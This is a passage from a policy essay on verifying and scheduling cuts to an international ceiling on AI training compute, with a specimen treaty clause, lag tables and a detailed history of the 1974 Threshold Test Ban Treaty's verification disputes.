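With a single tenfold cut, the ceiling doesn't fall until inspectors go from finding 16,000 missing H100s to finding 1,600. If they get stuck at 5,000, the parties gain nothing from the improvement. With two cuts, first to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then to 10²⁵, the ceiling would first fall once inspectors could find 4,800.

Splitting a reduction into smaller cuts also gives the parties more chances to block it. If two governments with vetoes each agree 90% of the time, one cut has an 81% chance of approval, and two in a row have a 66% chance. The 1962 outline handled this by making one decision for several yearly cuts. A compute treaty could do the same, provided the milestone matched the lowest ceiling in the series. Very small cuts are also impractical. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, the ceiling has to halve about every five months to keep capability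 constant, and one full trial of the inspectors may take that long.

The outline also tied inspection to the size of the reduction. Each country would divide its territory into zones and declare the total weapons in each. It would reveal where the weapons were in a zone only after other parties had chosen that zone for inspection. Inspectors would cover more zones as disarmament went on, and all of them by the end. Governments could group their data centres in the same way and open a larger share of the groups to inspection with each cut. A state worried about espionage would then reveal little at first, but inspectors who had seen a quarter of the groups would have only about a 25% chance of having checked the one hiding a violation.

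### A specimen clause

The clause below combines the milestone-or-date rule with a limited right to postpone. The wording is the author's own, not taken from any treaty or proposal, and the numbers are illustrative.

> 1. The ceiling falls to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP no later than 9 months after this treaty enters into force, and to 10²⁵ FLOP no later than 18 months after.
>
> 2. Each cut takes effect 30 days after the Panel certifies that inspectors have at least a 90% chance of detecting, within 60 days, the loss of 4,800 H100-equivalents (for the first cut) or 1,600 (for the second). If the Panel has not certified this, the cut takes effect on the date in paragraph 1.
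>
> 3. Before that date, the Panel may find that inspectors do not meet the standard. Each finding postpones the cut by three months. The Panel may make at most two such findings for each cut, and a postponement does not change the date of any later cut.
>
> 4. The Panel has seven members: two named by the United States, two by China and three by the states listed in the Annex. It decides by five votes. The Panel sends its reasons to all parties at the same time.
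>
> 5. A party that refuses inspectors access for more than seven days is in breach. Exporting parties stop AI chip deliveries to it until inspectors enter. The Panel may not rely on that refusal to postpone a cut.
>
> 6. If inspectors no longer meet the standard after a cut, the ceiling stays in force, and operators switch off declared chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. The parties may raise the ceiling only if the Panel finds that a party has exceeded it.

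If verification for the second cut is ready in month 12, the ceiling reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in month 13. If verification isn't ready until month 30, the Panel can postpone the cut only until month 24, and the parties then spend six months under a ceiling they can't fully check. A government that fears a secret rival more than it fears better algorithms would want to remove the limit on postponements. The result would be a milestone rule, under which the cut might never come.

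### Faults to look for in a draft

- The milestone doesn't give a cluster size, a chance of detection and a time limit.
- The standard fits the ceiling already in force instead of the next one.
- A government can delay a cut by keeping inspectors out of its own sites.
- A country outside the treaty can hold up a cut by refusing to join.
- The text explains how to object but not what happens after a second failed vote.
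- A date brings a benefit to a party that is openly breaking the agreement.
- Helping inspectors early earns a government nothing except an earlier cut.
- The ceiling rises automatically when verification gets worse.
- The power to respond to a violation expires while the violation could still do harm.
- Postponing one cut pushes back all the later ones.

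## Dealing with verification that falls behind schedule

Inspectors can get better every year and still fall behind, because the ceiling they have to check keeps dropping. Suppose a treaty starts with a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, so the ceiling has to fall just as fast. Suppose a government could at first hide 10,000 H100s, and inspectors halve this number every year, which would be good progress. Using these illustrative figures, the table compares the ceiling the parties need with the lowest one inspectors can verify, assuming a 180-day run at 40% utilisation.

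| Time | Lowest verifiable ceiling (FLOP) | Ceiling needed at sixfold growth | Gap and lag | Ceiling needed at threefold growth | Gap and lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 0.6 times, no lag | 10²⁶ | 0.6 times, no lag |
| 1 year | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times, 11 months | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.9 times, no lag |
| 2 years | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 times, 2.5 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 times, 6 months |
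| 3 years | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 17 times, 4.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 times, 13 months |

The gap is the ceiling inspectors can verify divided by the ceiling the parties need now. The lag is how much longer inspectors would take, at the same pace, to verify the needed ceiling. With sixfold growth, inspectors start ahead but fall behind after about five months, and each year after that adds about 19 months to the lag. With threefold growth, they keep up for 14 months, and each year after that adds only seven months.

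If cuts to the cap wait for verification and fall behind efficiency growth, the shortfall also measures how far capability has risen. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, after three years developers could legally train with 17 times the effective compute that the treaty allowed at the start. If it grows threefold a year, they could train with about twice as much. For the cuts to keep up, inspectors have to get better at finding hidden clusters, so that the largest one a government could hide shrinks as fast as efficiency grows.

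### How a delay makes the next cut harder

Suppose the parties freeze the ceiling at 10²⁶ FLOP for 18 months while they wait for better inspections. With sixfold growth a year, they then need to cut the ceiling by a factor of about 15 to get back to the original level of capability. A 180-day run at the old ceiling took 16,000 H100s, but one at the new ceiling would take about 1,100, so inspectors would have to find clusters 15 times smaller. With threefold growth a year, the cut is a factor of about five.

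During those 18 months, the inspectors in the example reduce the number of hidden chips from 10,000 to about 3,500. They need roughly another 20 months to reach 1,100, and by then the ceiling has to fall by a further factor of 21. If the parties insist on making the whole catch-up cut at once, they will never make it. They should instead cut as far as the inspectors can verify at the time. In month 18 the inspectors could verify a ceiling of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the parties could cut by a factor of 4.5 immediately.

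A large cut is also harder to agree on than several small ones. Companies will have bought chips and planned training runs expecting the old cap to last, and they will lobby to keep it. Scher and colleagues add that the longer an agreement takes, the more likely it is that AI systems will speed up AI research, hardware will spread and bottlenecks in the chip supply chain will ease. The last two would make hidden chips harder to find.

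### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974, limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty took sixteen years to enter into force, largely because the two countries disagreed about verification.

The fullest account of how the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit was set is *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). They report that the head of the American arms control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 after the defence secretary insisted on it. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits, so the choice of 150 probably had more to do with protecting the American weapons programme than with verification.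 The treaty also gave both countries almost two years to test larger weapons before the limit applied.

Neither country ratified the treaty for years, but in 1976 each announced that it would observe the limit in the meantime, according to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. Over the next 14 years, the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

The argument was about how large the Soviet explosions were. Seismologists estimated the yield, q, from the magnitude, M, of the waves that reached their instruments:

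M = A + B log q + correction

They derived A and B mostly from American tests in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs seismic waves, but the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and transmits them well. So a Soviet test looked larger than an American one of the same yield, and the correction had to allow for this. The United States had known about the problem since 1965, when it set off an 80-kiloton device in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

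In 1977 a scientific panel advising the US Air Force agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction. The panel chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, because it didn't want to underestimate Soviet tests. Estimates for tests near the limit therefore stayed too high, and throughout the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* sides with the government, arguing that the Carter administration adopted the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and that this made tests that had appeared to be around 300 kilotons count as legal. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, reply that the accusations arose because the geology wasn't properly taken into account. The geologists have the better case, since the Alaskan result predated the treaty by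 nine years. The most telling evidence is in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, but the same methods put about as many American tests over it.

The treaty required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of two past or future tests for each distinct testing area, which would have let seismologists calibrate their formula. But this exchange was due only on ratification, and the US Senate would not ratify while senators doubted the yield estimates. The two countries didn't exchange the data until June 1988. The original treaty also gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported, so some experts doubted that the exchange would have been enough.

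President Reagan wanted to replace seismology with CORRTEX, an American method in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. At the American explosion in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, CORRTEX put the yield at about 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit, while Soviet seismic stations put it at 140. American officials said the test was legal and that neither side had a problem with it.

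The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) writes that the American measurements at the Soviet site settled the questions about Soviet compliance. But in its February 1990 report to Congress, the US government dropped the charge of "likely" violations and still said that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. In June the two governments agreed on new protocols, which allowed on-site measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection of those above 35. The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

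### What happened to the complete ban

Both countries had promised to keep negotiating towards a ban on all tests. President Carter withdrew the threshold treaty from the Senate to pursue the complete ban directly. His administration feared that opponents would attach conditions to the threshold treaty that ruled out a complete ban. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, said that the threshold treaty had to come first. When it finally went to the Senate for ratification, the Bush administration added that it would need to implement the treaty for an unspecified period before it could consider further limits.

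CORRTEX could not help monitor a complete test ban, because technicians have to know in advance where a test will take place. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior post in the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this as an advantage, because the more time negotiators spent on CORRTEX, the easier it would be to hold off demands for a complete ban.

Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the strategy worked and the obstacle was American unwillingness to stop testing. They weren't neutral. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations around the Soviet test site. But Gaffney, who opposed a test ban, described the same strategy.

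It's less clear that better verification would have produced a complete ban. The Reagan administration said openly that the United States had to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear deterrence, and it declined to join a Soviet testing moratorium that lasted from August 1985 to February 1987. Later events suggest verification was only part of the problem. The UN General Assembly adopted a complete ban in 1996, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999, as the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* records. The treaty still isn't in force, although its monitoring network is largely built and has detected every nuclear test North Korea has announced.

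The encouraging part of this history for a compute treaty is that both countries appear to have kept to the limit for 14 years while they argued about how to check it. But the limit was easy to keep, and a 150-kiloton bomb was no more powerful in 1990 than in 1976. The same amount of compute can produce more capable AI as algorithms improve, so a compute ceiling left unchanged for 14 years would become almost meaningless.

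### Why verification falls behind

Verification sometimes falls behind because the technology isn't ready and few people are working on it. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya reports that the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties drew about 40 people. If this is the cause of the delay, inspectors will fail their blind trials everywhere, including at neutral sites where the host is doing its best to help. More staff won't help much, and engineers on both sides will describe the same faults.

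An inspectorate may also have tools that work but too few people to use them. Its inspectors will pass their trials at the sites they visit, but they will visit too few sites. Equipment will sit in warehouses, unresolved anomalies will pile up and money will go unspent. A government can cause some of this by issuing visas slowly, so the parties should compare delays between countries. If sites in every country are waiting for inspectors, the inspectorate is probably at fault.

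If inspectors succeed at neutral sites and in most countries but keep failing in one, that country may be delaying on purpose. A stronger sign is a government complaining about missing evidence while preventing its collection. In 1979 the United States proposed putting an American seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk. When the Soviets accepted a few months later, Washington withdrew the offer because of export controls it had imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1987 the White House rejected a plan from members of Congress for twelve stations in the Soviet Union, while criticising seismologists for having no data from there. It also refused to publish yields from the Joint Verification Experiment, though the Soviets had apparently given permission.

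A government can also raise the standard whenever inspectors are about to meet it. In 1974 the United States accepted yield estimates accurate to within a factor of two. By the late 1980s it wanted a factor of 1.3, though the limit was still 150 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that many people thought officials had chosen 1.3 because CORRTEX could achieve it. The officials justified the change to Congress by saying that newer Soviet warheads were smaller than those of 1974, so an illegal test at 300 to 450 kilotons would now be useful.

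A stricter verification standard is legitimate when the cap has fallen or when someone has found a new way to cheat. A treaty could therefore require any government that asks for one to state what has changed since the parties agreed on the old standard. A determined government could still find a reason, but outside experts would have a specific claim to examine.

Obstruction can also come from inside a government. Van der Vink and Paine point out that the American institutions judging whether a test ban was verifiable opposed further limits. To avoid the same conflict of interest, a company or ministry that wants to train larger models shouldn't judge whether inspectors are ready for the next cut.

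### How much verification is enough

The Nixon and Ford administrations thought a factor-of-two uncertainty was adequate. They reasoned that the United States would detect a series of illegal tests, and that one test slightly over the limit wouldn't gain the Soviets much. Critics wanted more certainty. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, argues that remote seismology was not accurate enough for effective verification. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* calls a verifiable ban on all tests "a contradiction in terms", because no technology can rule out very small explosions with absolute certainty.

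By that standard, nobody could verify a complete ban on anything small. The Office of Technology Assessment agrees that some explosions will always be too small to monitor reliably, but it concludes that a complete ban can still be worth having if its benefits outweigh the harm that undetected tests could do. The study compares a treaty to a frozen river that neither side may cross. How thin the ice must be to deter them depends on how deep the water is and how much they want what is on the other bank.

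Officials in the 1980s made seismic monitoring of nuclear tests sound worse than it was. A Pentagon official told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300, "with 95 percent probability". In fact, if a country tested at 300 kilotons, the chance that seismologists would measure it at 150 or less was under 1 in 40. The chance of two such readings in a row was about 1 in 1,600, and of three about 1 in 64,000. A country trying to cheat couldn't count on a low reading, because the error could just as easily make the explosion look like 600 kilotons.

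This defence of imperfect checks is weaker for AI. A weapons designer usually needs several tests, and each is another chance to get caught. A government that wants a forbidden model may need only one successful training run. If inspectors have an independent 60% chance of detecting each violation, they would miss all three of a designer's tests 6% of the time, but they would miss a single training run 40% of the time. People who demand near-perfect verification of a compute cap therefore have a better argument than critics of the test ban had.

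A near-perfect standard for verification may be impossible to meet. Showing with 95% confidence that inspectors detect at least 99.9% of violations would take about 3,000 blind trials without a miss. No inspectorate could stage that many full searches of a country before the ceiling became irrelevant. If a single dangerous model could do irreversible harm, that is also a reason against delaying reductions, because developers can legally train such a model while the ceiling stays high.

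The threshold treaty had a sensible provision for uncertainty that a compute treaty could copy. Engineers can't predict a bomb's yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. A developer could similarly exceed a compute ceiling by a few per cent because of a counting error. An explicit margin for such errors would let inspectors spend their time on hidden clusters instead.

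### What the parties can do about it

Governments can build the verification system before they have a treaty. Harack and colleagues argue that investing now can widen what is politically possible later. In the sixfold example, suppose inspectors had started two years earlier, so that a government could hide only 2,500 chips on the first day. The inspectors would then keep up for 20 months instead of five, and the gap after three years would be about 4 instead of 17. With threefold growth they would keep up for more than four and a half years. The head start costs money and means sharing some technical methods with a rival before getting anything in return. It also isn't enough if a government doesn't want the limit, as the complete test ban shows.

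A treaty can also help build its own verification system. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment described a phased approach to limiting nuclear tests that resembles a schedule of verified cuts. The United States and the Soviet Union would begin with a limit of 10 kilotons, which existing methods could already monitor with high confidence, but they would install a network designed for a limit of 1 to 2 kilotons. After operating it for some years, they would know how well seismic waves travelled through Soviet rock and how much background noise there was, and they could lower the limit to whatever the network could verify. They would repeat the process at periodic reviews.

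The two governments never tried this, but designing verification for a later limit from the start is a good idea for compute too. If inspectors install equipment that is only good enough for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, they will have to replace it for the next cut. The nuclear plan could move slowly, though, because the amount a designer can learn from a 10-kiloton test doesn't grow sixfold every year. A compute treaty on the same plan would need reviews every few months, and inspectors would rarely have years of operating experience before a cut.

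Until the better tools are ready, inspectors and intelligence agencies can do more of the verification. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked alongside staff, questioned them and examined the hardware could already make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. This is plausible inside a declared data centre but not for a hidden cluster, and it requires the host to let foreigners see a great deal. Satellites and intercepted messages are less intrusive, but a government may not be able to show a rival what it knows without revealing how it found out.

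MIRI's draft treaty requires chips that inspectors can't check to be switched off, which makes the owner pay for the delay. If inspectors could verify only 12 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, the other 8 million would sit idle. At 2025 prices, those idle chips would have cost about $250 billion to buy. Governments might respond by lowering the standard of inspection until they could turn the chips back on. The rule also applies only to declared chips, so it solves the problem of declared data centres that inspectors can't monitor but doesn't address hidden clusters.

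Fixed dates can keep the cap falling on schedule when inspectors fall behind, but honest parties then bear the risk. In the sixfold example, the scheduled cap after two years would be 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while a government could hide enough chips for a run 5.6 times larger.

Interim tests of models can show how urgent a cut is. The parties can wait a few more months for inspectors if the best models trained under the current ceiling are no more capable than last year's, but they have a reason to cut immediately if the models are much better. A commenter on the forum post *a system overview for near term low trust ii compute* suggests that verification should begin with finished models in use, and that audits after training could fill the gap until inspectors can verify training itself. However, these audits come too late to prevent a dangerous model from being trained, and inspectors can test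 only the models that developers give them. Tests may also underestimate a new model because its developers don't yet know how to get the best performance out of it.

Slowing the growth of efficiency has the largest effect in the example. If research limits reduced that growth from sixfold to threefold a year, the gap after three years would be about 2 instead of 17. If they reduced it to twofold, inspectors would never fall behind. Without research limits, inspectors could keep the gap to about 2 only by cutting the number of hideable chips fourfold every year, rather than twofold as the example assumes.

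Scher and colleagues would ban two sorts of research: work that advances AI towards superintelligence, and work that would undermine verification. The second ban matters because a better method of training across many small sites, for example, would immediately make existing inspections less useful. Both bans would be hard to enforce, since researchers can develop an idea with few chips and carry it across a border in their heads. Scher and colleagues would rely on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers. The bans would also stop some useful science, and many researchers would regard them as censorship. Even a partly effective ban would help. If it slowed growth from sixfold to fourfold a year, the gap after three years would shrink from a factor of 17 to a factor of 5.

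### Ceilings too low to check

At some point there are too many suitable computers for inspectors to find the few that matter. Seismologists had the same difficulty with small explosions. Their instruments in Norway easily detected a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. But the smaller the explosion, the more earthquakes and quarry blasts there were that looked like it, particularly if it was muffled by a large underground cavity. The Office of Technology Assessment found no convincing evidence that existing technology could identify muffled tests below 1 or 2 kilotons, however many stations the network had.

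For compute, the floor depends on how much hardware people may keep without monitoring. MIRI's draft would allow unmonitored groups of up to 16 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, but only six months to perform 10²³ FLOP.

Developers are unlikely to train one model for five years while methods are improving quickly, because they could get a better model by the same date by waiting for newer methods and training for less time. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year and the developer can't change methods during the run, the best run length is 1 / ln g years, which is about seven months for sixfold growth and eleven months for threefold growth. Sixteen H100s would perform about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP in the shorter run and 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP in the longer one.

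A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves a margin of five to ten times over what the unmonitored chips could usefully do, but a ceiling of 10²³ leaves none. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the parties will need the 10²³ ceiling less than four years after starting at 10²⁶, or a little more than six years after if it grows threefold. The lowest workable ceiling is probably higher, because inspectors would also struggle to find an illegal group of 160 chips.

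Monitoring smaller groups would lower the floor, but the number of owners would grow quickly. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has more computing power than 16 H100s. About 100 of the best gaming graphics cards of 2022 would match those H100s in raw arithmetic, although the cards would exchange data more slowly. Inspectors could keep a register of servers that cost several hundred thousand dollars each, but they couldn't realistically visit everyone who owned a few gaming computers.

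A treaty shouldn't make cuts below this floor wait for a verification milestone, because inspectors will never reach that milestone. The parties can stop at the floor and rely on research limits to keep capability from rising, or they can buy back and destroy some of the unmonitored hardware. They can also lower the cap without good verification, if they think a ban that most people obey is worth having. The Office of Technology Assessment made the same argument for a complete nuclear test ban.

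### The case against making cuts wait

In the third year of the sixfold example, the ceiling is 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it waits for verification and 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP if it follows the calendar. Under both rules, the largest run that anyone could complete without being caught breaking the rules is 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But under the calendar, a government would need a hidden cluster of 1,250 H100s for a run that large, which most governments wouldn't have, whereas a ceiling that waits lets anyone do it openly.

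If the main danger is a model that nobody can control, there is a strong objection to making cuts wait for verification. More developers working at the higher compute level means more chances of an accident, and all of them can hire openly and share what they learn. Each year of delay also gives governments that prefer the higher cap a better excuse to keep it. The treaty may also persuade the public that somebody is dealing with the problem. In 1988, White House officials admitted to *Scientific American* that they hoped the appearance of progress would take momentum away from supporters of a complete nuclear test ban.

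But governments care about who has the largest model as well as how large it is. Under the calendar, a cheat could use 17 times as much compute as its rivals. A government that expected this might refuse to sign, or might hide a cluster of its own as insurance, leaving several secret projects instead of one. Under the waiting rule, a hidden cluster gives its owner no advantage in the size of a training run. The comparison therefore favours the calendar only if most governments sign and comply anyway.

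Supporters of waiting can also say that the test ban's opponents used verification as an excuse and would have found another. Removing the condition wouldn't have made the Reagan administration want to stop testing. Much of the harm comes from waiting without a limit. If the parties can postpone a cut by at most six months, and later cuts keep their dates, effective compute at the ceiling rises during the delay by a factor of at most 2.4 if growth is sixfold a year, or 1.7 if it is threefold.

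That answers the objection for a short delay, but not for a condition with no end date. With sixfold growth, an open-ended condition removes most of the ceiling's intended benefit within two or three years. With threefold growth, the gap after three years is only about two, and a government might reasonably accept that in return for knowing that its rival was complying.
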